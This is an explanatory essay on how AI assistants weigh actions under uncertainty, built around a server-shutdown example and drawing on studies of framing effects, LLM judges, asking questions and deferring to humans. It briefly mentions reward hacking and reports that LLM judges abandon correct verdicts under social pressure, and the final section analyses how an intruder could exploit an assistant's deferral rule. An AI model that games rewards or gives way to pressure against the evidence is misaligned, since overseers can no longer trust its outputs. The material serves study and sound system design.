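One remedy is to reward the system for keeping some randomness in its choices, which is called entropy regularisation. The system then picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(value/α), where α sets the strength of the bonus. Xu proves that an error of e in the reward shifts these probabilities by at most e/(2α(1 − γ)). For the single choice about the server, they would be as follows:

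| Gain from shutting down | Chance of shutting down, no bonus | α = 1 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 88% | 55% |
| −1 | 0% | 27% | 48% |
| 19 | 100% | almost 100% | 87% |

With α at 10, the assistant's choice hardly changes as the gain passes zero. But the assistant also leaves the server running 13% of the time when shutting down would gain 19, which loses about 2.5 on average. A more common form of regularisation penalises the model for departing from its behaviour before this training. This breaks ties in favour of the old behaviour, which helps only if that behaviour was good.

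Developers can also train several reward models and combine their scores. Eisenstein and colleagues' *Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports that such ensembles reduce but don't eliminate reward hacking, where a system earns high scores without doing what people want. Models trained on the same comparisons can make the same errors. If the models disagree about whether to shut down the server or leave it running, the company at least knows which comparison to collect next.

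Asking reviewers to compare the two actions directly is far more efficient than inferring their preference. If reviewers are split evenly between the actions, 100 direct votes reveal about as much as 10,000 votes comparing each action with wiping the server, because a 99% preference leaves few votes going the other way to learn from. Xu and Kankanhalli suggest asking people to rank three or more options at once, which also reduces the sensitivity but makes each answer more work. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) trained reward models on four real datasets and tested them on the same task. The results were explained partly by how well the training comparisons connected to the test cases, in addition to how decisive the learned preferences were.

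More data of the same kind also makes rankings more stable, up to a point. In *DashArena* (2026), rankings of eight models based on 25 tasks ordered an average of 2.7 of the 28 model pairs differently from the ranking based on all 120 tasks. With 100 tasks the average was 0.8, though such a sample shares most of its tasks with the full set. The top three were always the same, but models in the middle still swapped places.

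Extra comparisons don't help much if the reward model relies on the wrong features. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), standard methods soon stopped improving as the number of comparisons rose from 200 to 2,000, because the new examples reinforced the same mistake. A method that also used people's reasons for their choices kept improving, and in a separate test it remained effective with 75% of the reasons missing.

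## How often do language models reverse their recommendations?

Developers can test a model's advice, whatever values it has learned, by describing the same facts in different ways. In the server case, "a 22% chance of intrusion" and "a 78% chance that the login is harmless" state the same probability, so the assistant should recommend the same action either way. Such experiments have found anything from almost no effect to reversals in most cases. The results depend a lot on which answers the model is allowed to give and on whether the prompt contains enough information to work out an answer.

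### One probability, two wordings

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal disputes. In one, someone is considering putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance that this will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance that it will not. Each scenario also had a neutral version, and each version appeared with four different probabilities from 20% to 80%, making 2,880 prompts. Seven models answered yes, no or uncertain to each prompt without seeing the other versions.

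The recommendation differed between the gain and loss versions in 32.4% of the 6,644 complete groups.

| Gain version | Loss version | Groups | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | No | 1,301 | 19.6% |
| Yes | Uncertain | 681 | 10.2% |
| Other changes to or from "uncertain" | | 129 | 1.9% |
| Yes to no, or no to yes | | 42 | 0.6% |
| Same answer | Same answer | 4,491 | 67.6% |

A test that counted only switches between yes and no would have found 42 of the 2,153 changes, or about 2%. Suppose the model's assessment of an action is a point on a scale that runs from "no" through "uncertain" to "yes", with a threshold on each side of "uncertain". The loss wording usually moves the point toward "no". A small move can cross one threshold, but only a move larger than the "uncertain" band can turn a yes into a no. Direct reversals can therefore be rare even if wording has a considerable effect.

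How much these changes matter depends on what happens after the model answers "uncertain". If the assistant leaves the server running whenever it is uncertain, then "uncertain" and "no" have the same result, and changes between them, the most common kind, make no difference. Under that rule, the wording would change the action in only 11% to 13% of groups. If the assistant calls an engineer whenever it is uncertain, every change affects the action.

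GPT-4o-mini changed its recommendation most often, in 63.3% of groups. The rates for the other models were 33.4% for GPT-5, 32.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 29.2% for GPT-4.1-mini, 23.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, 22.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B. Newer models have superseded all seven, but GPT-5 was less consistent than the older GPT-4.1-mini, so a newer model won't necessarily change its recommendations less often.

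The study measures consistency and can't show which answer was right. An investor who knows only that there is a 60% chance of a "positive financial outcome" can't calculate whether to invest, so "uncertain" may be the best answer to both versions. A user who writes "there's a 40% chance it won't work" may also be expressing worry, and an adviser could reasonably take that into account.

### How much of the change is noise?

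A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so some of these changes might have happened without any rewording. To check, Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 of the scenarios in a conversational style and ran each prompt three times on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two answers to the same wording disagreed 7.1% of the time, while answers to the gain and loss wordings disagreed 34.3% of the time, so most of the changes were due to the wording.

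They also tried two remedies on these scenarios. The rates below compare one gain answer with one loss answer from the same round.

| Prompt | Recommendation changed |
|---|---|
| Conversational wording | 34.2% |
| Same, with an instruction to base the advice on the probabilities and not their phrasing | 22.8% |
| Both probabilities stated | 6.7% |

The last figure is about the same as the noise because stating both probabilities made the gain and loss prompts identical. Both gave a 60% probability of a positive outcome and a 40% probability of no positive outcome, so only the variation between runs remained. The remedy removes the difference in wording from the prompts, but the model may still be as sensitive to wording as before. A harder test would put the unfavourable probability first in half the prompts.

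Stating both probabilities is still a good remedy. When there are only two outcomes, ordinary software can calculate the missing probability, so the company could write every alert as "22% intrusion, 78% harmless". It would have to list the outcomes in the same order every time.

### Removing the "uncertain" option

Direct reversals become common when a model has to choose between two actions. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) offered models a safe option and a gamble, as in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. In some scenarios, money, equipment or forest was at stake instead of lives.

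All six models tested chose the safe option less often when the scenario described losses instead of gains. The drop ranged from 27 percentage points (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 79 points (Llama 4 Maverick). GPT-4.1 chose the safe option every time under gain wording and 38% of the time under loss wording. The other three models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3 235B. None of the six used step-by-step reasoning in this test, and newer models have superseded them all. In half the scenarios, as in the disease problem, the two options had the same average outcome.

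Before choosing, the models could read up to four cards with details such as cost and timing. The gap between the wordings shrank in 17 of 18 comparisons, but Chandramouli and Gernand could rule out a gap of 10 points or more in only two. GPT-4o-mini's gap was 66 points with four cards and 60 with none. Most of the cards counted against the gamble, so the smaller gaps may partly reflect better reasons to choose the safe option.

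A single scenario can make a model look much more or less consistent than it is. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, almost all of the gap that remained after reading cards came from an outbreak scenario in which "400 people will die for certain". Without the outbreak scenarios, the gap was at most 3 points.

### Why emotional stories had almost no effect

Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, found far more stable decisions in grade appeals, loan applications and emergency triage. In one case, a lender requires a credit score of at least 680 and the applicant has 672. One prompt added a vivid story of hardship, and another added an irrelevant passage of similar length, such as one about a botanical garden. The right decision under both prompts is to refuse the loan.

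Across nine cases and eight models, the stories lowered the rate of favourable decisions by an average of 0.1 percentage points. Decisions differed in 2.9% of 6,734 matched pairs. These changes went in both directions almost equally often, which suggests noise, though repeating identical prompts would test that more directly. The models were GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3-0324, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-32B, all since superseded.

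Differences in how the studies measured changes could explain the contrast with the first study. Chun and Elkins allowed only two decisions per case, so every change they counted was a direct reversal. Their rate was 2.9%, while the first study's rate of direct reversals was even lower, at 0.63%. But Chandramouli and Gernand also allowed only two answers and found very large effects, so the measure can't be the whole explanation.

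The studies also differed in what they changed. The hardship story left the deciding fact, a score of 672, unchanged, while the other two studies reworded the deciding fact itself. A model can disregard a story it identifies as irrelevant, but it has to use the reworded sentence, because no other sentence gives the probability.

The lender's rule also required no judgement from the model. Chun and Elkins removed the rules that excluded personal stories and mixed the stories in with the facts, but kept the numerical cut-offs. The rate of favourable decisions rose by 2.4 points, which was within the margin of error. In a separate test with cases that called for judgement, the largest shift was 8.2 points, when the model had to decide whether a student had made "substantial progress", though this estimate was also too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

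Evidence from gambles supports the idea that complete information makes models more consistent. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models pairs of gambles, showing either the payoffs and probabilities or a history of payoffs. Among the leading models, those trained to reason (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) usually chose the gamble with the higher average payoff, and neither gain-loss wording nor the order of the options affected them much. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 were much more sensitive to both. These models, too, have since been superseded.

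Gemini 2.5 Pro is the most informative case because it was stable here but changed its advice in 32.6% of groups in the first study. The gambles included everything needed to calculate an answer, but the startup scenario didn't specify how good success or how bad failure would be, so the model had to supply those values itself. The two studies also used different answer formats, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, missing values seem the most likely reason for much of the instability, and the type of change probably explains some of the rest.

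### Do models act on the probabilities they state?

If the assistant reports a 22% chance of intrusion, the company would like to know whether the assistant's decisions are consistent with that probability. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked each of nine models 16 questions about 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social-science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision.

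Several decisions came in three equivalent forms. For example, the model might have to

- act if the probability is above 20%,
- treat a missed case as four times as costly as a false alarm, or
- take a bet that wins 4 points if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't.

All three have a threshold of 0.20, the same as the server's. GPT-5.6 Terra used thresholds close to the instructed ones in every form. Weaker models, such as Gemma 3 4B, used different thresholds for different forms, and often needed a higher probability to act when the action was a bet. Risk aversion could justify some extra caution about bets. The result also fits the idea that clear rules help, at least for stronger models.

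Smolin and Wilder then inferred a single degree of belief for each case from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the best models, the probability stated in reply to one direct question had over 90% of the inferred belief's predictive power above chance.

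A model's decisions can reflect information that its stated probability leaves out. This would be the case if the assistant reported 22% for two groups of logins but shut the server down only for the first group, and break-ins turned out to be more common in that group. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* looked for this pattern in four medical diagnosis tasks and found it for every model tested (GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout). Knowing the model's decision as well as its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by about 5% to 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama. Newer models have since replaced all of these, as well as GPT-5.6 Terra.

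The stated probability also depends on the reasoning before it. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case several times, then asked for several probabilities after each line of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the lines of reasoning. A developer who measures noise should therefore rerun the reasoning as well as the final answer.

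### How closely do choices follow expected utility?

A model could be consistent across wordings and still choose badly. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, measures how strongly an agent's choices respond to differences in expected utility. The measure uses the same choice formula as entropy regularisation, with a sensitivity k in place of 1/α. At k = 0 the agent chooses at random, and when k is large it almost always picks the better action.

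Helzner estimated k for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now superseded, on choices among insurance claims and among gambles. Helzner tested each model at five settings of temperature, which controls how random the output is. GPT-4o's sensitivity on the insurance task very probably fell as the temperature rose. Claude showed no detectable trend of this kind, but the experiment could reliably have detected only a change large enough to roughly halve its sensitivity.

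The method has to infer the agent's beliefs and values from the same choices, and can't determine them precisely. A high k means the choices fit *some* set of beliefs and values, which may not be the company's. The estimates also depend on the design of the task, so a k of 50 on insurance claims can't be compared with a k of 50 on server alerts.

### Judges that change their verdicts

Developers often use one model to judge the answers of others. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both now superseded, each judge 100 pairs of answers and pick the better one in each pair. When they repeated the prompt, 2 of the 200 verdicts changed. None changed when they neutrally asked the judge to reconsider.

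They then challenged each verdict by expressing doubt, saying that experts disagreed, or arguing for the other answer. The judges changed 49% of their verdicts overall and 74% when told that experts disagreed. Their stated confidence was at least 70 out of 100 throughout, so it was not useful for predicting which verdicts would change.

Expert disagreement would be evidence if it existed, so changing a verdict in response to it isn't necessarily a mistake. But where human preferences were known, 64% of the changes moved away from them.

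In a second test, the challenge favoured an answer chosen without regard to the verdict, so it supported the judge about half the time. The judges changed 19.4% of their verdicts, switching away from the favoured answer about as often as towards it. These figures imply that judges gave in to about 18% of the challenges that opposed their verdicts, compared with 49% in the first test. The judges were clearly less reliable than the repeated prompts suggested, but it's hard to say by how much.

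### A test for the server assistant

The company can combine these methods into one test. Each prompt should state the benefit of 80 and the cost of 20 so that it has a right answer.

| Alert | Gain from shutting down | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 22% chance of intrusion | 2 | Shut down |
| 78% chance that the login is harmless | 2 | Shut down |
| 21% chance of intrusion | 1 | Shut down |
| 19% chance of intrusion | −1 | Leave running |
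| 5% chance of intrusion | −15 | Leave running |
| 39% chance of intrusion | 19 | Shut down |

The company should first run the top prompt many times to measure the noise, then do the same with the second. It should compare how often the assistant recommends a shutdown under each wording, because counting disagreements between pairs of runs can make the effect look small. Suppose the rates are 90% and 60%. Two runs with the same wording disagree 33% of the time on average, and two runs with different wordings disagree 42% of the time. The excess is only 9 points, although the wording changed the recommendation rate by 30. With two possible answers,

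excess disagreement = (difference between the two rates)²,

and here 0.30² = 0.09.

To show that the wording doesn't matter, the company should decide beforehand how large a gap it can tolerate and require the whole confidence interval to fall within that limit. Failing to find a difference isn't enough, since the company may have run too few prompts. With 120 runs per wording and shutdown rates near 90%, the 95% interval extends about 8 points either side of the measured gap. If the limit is 10 points, the measured gap would have to be about 2 points or less.

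An assistant that always shut the server down would pass this part of the test, so the company also has to change the probability. The recommendation should stay the same at 21% and reverse at 19%. Chun and Elkins included a similar check by raising the loan applicant's credit score from 672 to 700, which should turn a refusal into an approval. Across all their cases, the models responded correctly to such changes 82.2% of the time. The rate was at least 97% in four of the loan and triage cases, but only 44% and 55% in two of the grade appeals. In those two appeals, the small effect of emotional stories is weak evidence of good judgement, because the models often failed to respond to relevant facts too.

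The company should also reword the alerts at 5% and 39%, because a wrong answer there costs far more than one near the threshold.

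## When should an AI agent act, ask, defer or abstain?

In the last section's test, the assistant could recommend only shutting the server down or leaving it running. A working assistant can also ask a question, hand the decision to an engineer or decline to choose. All of these have drawbacks, so uncertainty alone doesn't justify them. If p could be anything from 0.30 to 0.60, for example, the assistant is very uncertain but should still shut the server down, because that is the better action throughout the range.

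### Acting without knowing everything

*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a rule. The agent considers every set of preferences or aims that fits what the user has said and works out which actions would be acceptable under each.

- If one action is acceptable under all of them, the agent takes it.
- If each has an acceptable action but no action suits them all, the agent asks the question that separates them.
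- If the user's constraints rule out every action, the agent proposes the cheapest change the user permits, with an action that would then work.

Suppose a group looking for an apartment hasn't said whether it would rather have a balcony or a parking space. If the same apartment is best either way, the agent doesn't need to ask. If no apartment meets both the budget and the limit on commuting time, asking about balconies won't help, and the agent should suggest relaxing one of those limits.

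Li and colleagues tested language models on 4,320 tasks about allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments and matching people. The tasks came in pairs that shared a source of difficulty, such as a missing preference. In each pair, the model should act on one task and ask or propose a change on the other, so a model that asked whenever a preference was missing would get only half of those tasks right.

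GPT-6 Astra made 92.6% of the decisions correctly and got both tasks right in 85.6% of pairs. Of its 321 errors, 303 were on tasks where it should have acted, so its error rate was about 14% on those tasks and under 1% on the others. Claude Sonnet 5 had the same bias, with 468 of its 551 errors on tasks where it should have acted.

Some of this bias came from the instructions. On half of the tasks, Li and colleagues also tried a second version of the instructions, which listed the decisions the model could choose from and what each had to include, such as a specific action or question. A third version also required evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference.

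| Correct decisions | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 92.6% | 85.7% | 92.1% |
| Answer spelled out | 94.6% | 90.6% | 95.8% |
| Answer spelled out, with evidence | 97.6% | 94.2% | 97.0% |

The share of Astra's responses that were correct in every detail rose much more, from 50.8% to 94.4%, when the instructions spelled out what the answer should contain. Most of that rise is weak evidence of better judgement. For example, under the original instructions, Astra was right every time it had to propose changing a constraint, but it always left out a field that the wording hadn't clearly requested. The gain from asking for evidence is more interesting, because a model that has written down the best action under each possibility only has to compare them to see whether the same action is best in every case.

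The company could require the same of its assistant. With p between 0.05 and 0.39, the assistant would write "leave running" for the bottom of the range and "shut down" for the top, and conclude that neither is best across the whole range. If it could also watch for an hour and then decide, watching would be the best of the three options at both ends, so the assistant wouldn't need to ask about p.

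The rule depends on which actions count as acceptable. If only the best action is acceptable, the assistant has to ask whenever the threshold of 0.20 lies inside the range, however little is at stake. If any action within 5 of the best is acceptable, both actions qualify for every p from 0.15 to 0.25, so the assistant can take either. The rule also doesn't account for how likely each possibility is or for the drawbacks of asking.

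### What is a question worth?

Decision theorists have a standard way to include both. They value a question, like perfect information, by how much better the agent can expect to do if it chooses after the answer instead of now. The agent should ask if this gain exceeds the loss from asking. In the server example, the EVPI for p was 7.5 in the wide version (0.05 or 0.39) and 1 in the narrow one (0.18 or 0.26). If asking lowers the payoff by 3 and the answer would be perfectly informative, the assistant should ask in the wide version but not in the narrow one. Under the strict version of the shared-action rule, it would ask in both.

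Most answers are less than perfect. Suppose an analyst can say whether p is 0.05 or 0.39, but is right only with probability a. If she says 0.39, the average p becomes 0.05 + 0.34a, and shutting down gains 34a − 15. If she says 0.05, the assistant leaves the server running and gains nothing. Each answer is equally likely, and the assistant already expects to gain 2 without asking, so her answer is worth

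(34a − 15)/2 − 2 = 17a − 9.5.

An answer from an analyst who is right 90% of the time is worth 5.8, compared with 2.4 if she is right 70% of the time. If asking her costs 3, the assistant should ask only if she is right at least 74% of the time. Below about 56%, her answer is worth nothing because it would never change the decision.

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built this calculation into a language model agent. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want. For each question it could ask, it predicts the possible answers and re-estimates those probabilities given each answer. It then subtracts each question's cost from its value, asks the question with the highest result, and acts once no result is positive.

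Dong and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both now superseded, on guessing animals, diagnosing diseases, recommending flights and shopping online. They compared the rule with alternatives such as asking a fixed number of questions or asking until the model was confident enough, which they tuned for each task and penalty for asking. The rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Because a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess, the model using the rule kept asking about diseases after a confidence rule would have stopped.

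The rule did worse when questions were expensive. These are Gemini's average scores on a mixture of animals and diseases:

| Cost per question | Value-of-information rule | Best tuned alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 (ask until 90% confident) |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 (ask until 90% confident) |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 (ask five questions) |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 (ask until 50% confident) |
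| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (ask nothing) |

With accurate probabilities, the rule can't do worse on average than asking nothing, because it asks only when the expected gain exceeds the cost. Unless the loss in the last row was chance, the model must have overestimated the gain from asking. The model supplies its own probabilities, and Dong and colleagues found that these were less reliable for diseases than for animals. The company should therefore check the assistant's predictions about answers against the answers people give.

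A question can also be informative without being worth asking. Learning whether p is 0.30 or 0.60 would remove a lot of uncertainty but wouldn't change the decision. This matters for developers who train models to ask informative questions. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, rewarded a model for questions whose answers raised the probability it assigned to the user's true goal. In one comparison on customer-service tasks, an untrained model asked 4.2 questions per task and lowered the success rate from 15.4% to 14.9%. After training, it asked 1.3 questions and raised the rate to 17.8%.

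Information gain was a reasonable stand-in for value there because the user's goal largely determined what the agent should do. It would work less well for an input like p, which matters only for whether it is above or below 0.20.

### Handing over the decision

The assistant can also pass the whole decision to someone else. The theory goes back to a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970, which Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, set out in their survey. Suppose a system loses 1 for a wrong answer, nothing for a right one, and λ for declining to answer. If its most likely answer has probability m, answering has an expected loss of 1 − m. The system should therefore decline when

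m < 1 − λ.

If declining costs 0.1, the system should answer only when it is at least 90% sure.

Chow's rule assumes that all errors are equally bad and that declining always costs the same. But when a system declines, a person often has to answer instead, and that person can be wrong too. *Learning to defer*, a method that dates from 2018, takes this into account. The system should hand over a case when

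its own expected loss > the person's expected loss + the cost of asking.

For the server, we can measure loss against what the company would gain if it knew whether there was an intruder tonight. At p = 0.22 the assistant shuts the server down, which loses 20 if the login is harmless, so its expected loss is 0.78 × 20 = 15.6. Suppose waking an engineer costs 5, and after inspecting the server she is wrong 10% of the time, whether or not there is an intruder. Her expected loss is

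0.1 × (0.22 × 80 + 0.78 × 20) = 3.3.

Adding the 5 for waking her gives 8.3, so the assistant should hand the decision to her. If she is wrong 40% of the time, the total is 18.3 and the assistant should decide for itself. The two options break even when she is wrong about 32% of the time.

The assistant doesn't have to do what the engineer says. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) distinguishes getting an expert's answer from adopting it unchanged. Suppose p is 0.50 and an engineer who is wrong a quarter of the time says the login is harmless. The probability of intrusion falls to 0.25, which is still above the threshold, so the assistant should shut the server down anyway. If it always followed her answer, its expected loss would be 12.5, compared with 10 if it never asked. But the assistant should shut the server down whatever she says, so it has no reason to wake her.

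### Why is low confidence the wrong trigger?

A simpler design is to call an engineer whenever the assistant's confidence falls below some level. Suppose the engineer can tell for certain whether there is an intruder.

| Probability of intrusion | Assistant's confidence in the likelier state | Value of the engineer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 4 |
| 0.20 | 80% | 16 |
| 0.50 | 50% | 10 |
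| 0.80 | 80% | 4 |

The assistant is equally confident at probabilities of 0.20 and 0.80, but the answer is worth four times as much at 0.20. Its confidence is lowest at 0.50, yet the answer is worth most at the decision threshold. If the call costs 5, the assistant should make it at 0.20 and 0.50 but not at 0.05 or 0.80, and no confidence cutoff produces that pattern.

A single confidence score also mixes up different reasons for being unsure. An agent told to "find me a shirt" may be unsure because many shirts are similar or because the user gave no size, but it needs to ask the user only about the size. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had models rate their confidence in the next action separately from how unclear the request was, and ask when the request was too unclear. Half of the test tasks left out something important. On simulated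 household tasks, this method scored 73% higher on average than a single confidence rating, using a measure that penalises both needless and missed questions.

Even an accurate prediction of failure doesn't show that stepping in will help. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to watch AI agents and predict whether they would fail. Given a failing case and a successful one, it rated the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or warned the agent. On questions that required several steps of research, these interventions lowered the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% to 38.5% at best.

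The interventions rescued some runs that would have failed and ruined others that would have succeeded. Let f be the share of runs that fail without intervention, r the share of those that it rescues, and d the share of successful runs that it ruins. The success rate changes by f × r − (1 − f) × d, so intervening helps only if

f > d/(r + d).

This has the same form as the server threshold, cost/(cost + benefit). In a pilot on household tasks with another agent, r was 12% and d was 56%, so intervention would help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. It failed 89% of the time, and in the full test a warning raised its success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

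Undoing an action or issuing a vague warning is crude help, so an engineer with new evidence will probably rescue more runs and ruin fewer. Still, the company can measure r and d in a small trial before it lets anything interrupt its assistant. Vasudev and colleagues suggest that about 50 tasks are enough.

### Asking before it is too late

In a task with many steps, the agent must also decide when to ask. Lin and colleagues point out that two runs can be equally likely to fail but differ in how much a person could still do about it. For example, an agent can close a file it opened by mistake but can't take back an email it sent to the wrong customer. Waiting to ask gives the agent more evidence about whether it needs help, but an irreversible step in the meantime may make the help useless.

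Gulati, Gupta and colleagues measured how quickly an answer loses its value in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026). They removed a detail from each task and supplied it at a fixed point during the run. The table gives the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded on tasks that required software tools.

| When the agent got the detail | Missing goal | Missing data source |
|---|---|---|
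| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An agent can waste all its work if it doesn't know the goal, but it can sometimes find out for itself which data to use. In Gulati and colleagues' results on code repair, agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through still succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% for those that never learned it. The results therefore don't support, in general, their statement that a clarification after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than none at all. Many of the groups were small, so differences of a few points mean little.

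The models tested, all since superseded, didn't time their questions well. On simulated office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Astra tended to ask too much in the shared-action test, but these results show that models don't always do so. That test listed asking among the permitted answers, whereas an agent in the middle of a task has to come up with that option itself.

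Uncertainty can also rise too late to be a good trigger for deferring. In *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026), a small model carried out household tasks in a text simulation and handed steps to a larger model when it was unsure of its next action. With GPT-5.2 taking about 15% of the steps, the pair completed 80.8% of tasks at a cost of about $16. GPT-5.2 alone completed 78.3% at a cost of about $45. When steps were handed over at random, with the same target number of calls, the pair completed 77.0%. Much of the benefit therefore came from having a stronger model take some steps, and less from choosing which ones.

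Most of the handovers based on uncertainty came late in the run, because the small model's uncertainty rose as a failing attempt went on. The larger model could evidently still rescue many of these attempts, but it couldn't have undone an irreversible action such as sending an email.

It is safer to have every irreversible action trigger a check. The company could require an engineer's approval before the assistant wipes any server, however confident the assistant is, and let it lock accounts on its own. This rule will sometimes wake an engineer unnecessarily, but it doesn't rely on the assistant noticing its own mistakes.

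### What does abstaining cost?

Abstaining leaves the server running, which gives up an expected gain of 2 at p = 0.22 and 19 at p = 0.39. If waiting an hour for an engineer reduces the benefit of a justified shutdown from 80 to 70, as in the earlier example, the delay loses 2.2 on average at p = 0.22, in addition to the 5 lost by waking her.

The company can reduce these costs by having the assistant act provisionally. The assistant could lock the suspicious account, or shut the server down if p is above 0.20, and let the engineer reverse the decision when she replies. The company should also decide beforehand what happens if she never replies. Otherwise the fallback is whatever the software does by default.

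Another objection is that the person may be no surer than the assistant. An engineer who sees only the same alert has nothing to add, and a manager whose estimate of the cost of an outage changes with the wording of the question can't settle a decision that depends on that estimate. Lin and colleagues warn against asking users about facts they may not know. The assistant should ask users what they want and look elsewhere for facts. It should also send the engineer evidence to inspect and record how often each engineer is right, since the deferral rule uses that error rate.

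Some people will want a human to decide even if she is no more accurate than the assistant, so that someone is accountable. That can be a good reason, but it applies equally to clear-cut decisions. A company that holds this view should list the kinds of decision that require a person, rather than hand over only the close calls.

Frequent questions also tire the people who answer them. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), a test of whether agents know when to ask for help, notes that an agent that asks fifty questions per task is slower than doing the work by hand. Dong and colleagues assign the same penalty to every question, which they acknowledge is a simplification. Suppose a tenth call in one night would tire the engineer enough to raise her error rate on the other nine by one percentage point. At p = 0.22, this would add about 0.33 to the expected loss on each of those nine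 calls, or about 3 in total, so the penalty for the tenth call should be 8 instead of 5.

The company could decide how many calls its engineers can handle and reserve those calls for the cases where an answer is worth most. It could also combine questions about logins that share the same unknown p.

The hardest objection is that other people can exploit the assistant's caution. Suppose the assistant wakes an engineer whenever p is between 0.15 and 0.25, and leaves the server running until she replies. A login that scores 0.27 would normally cause a shutdown. If the assistant couldn't defer, an intruder would have to lower that score to below 0.20 to keep the server running. Because it can defer, he only has to lower the score to 0.25, perhaps by logging in at a more ordinary hour, and the server will stay up until the engineer answers. He could also send dozens of harmless logins that score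 0.16, so that she is exhausted or busy when the real one arrives.

Some attempts to force a deferral wouldn't require changing any facts. In the advice experiments described earlier, stating the same odds as a chance of failure often changed a model's answer from "yes" to "uncertain", so whoever writes the alert might be able to cause a deferral through wording alone. A sales manager who dislikes outages could have a similar effect by always insisting that they might cost 30, so that neither action ever looks clearly better.

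Acting provisionally removes much of the intruder's advantage. If the assistant follows its own estimate until the engineer replies, the intruder must get the score below 0.20 to keep the server up, just as he would without deferral. He can still try to overwhelm the engineer, so the assistant should group similar alerts and limit how many calls one source can trigger. It should also base p partly on evidence that an outsider can't easily alter, such as which programs are running on the server. The company can set the cost of an outage in advance and review it on a set date, so that neither the sales manager nor anyone else can stop a shutdown by revising the figure that night.
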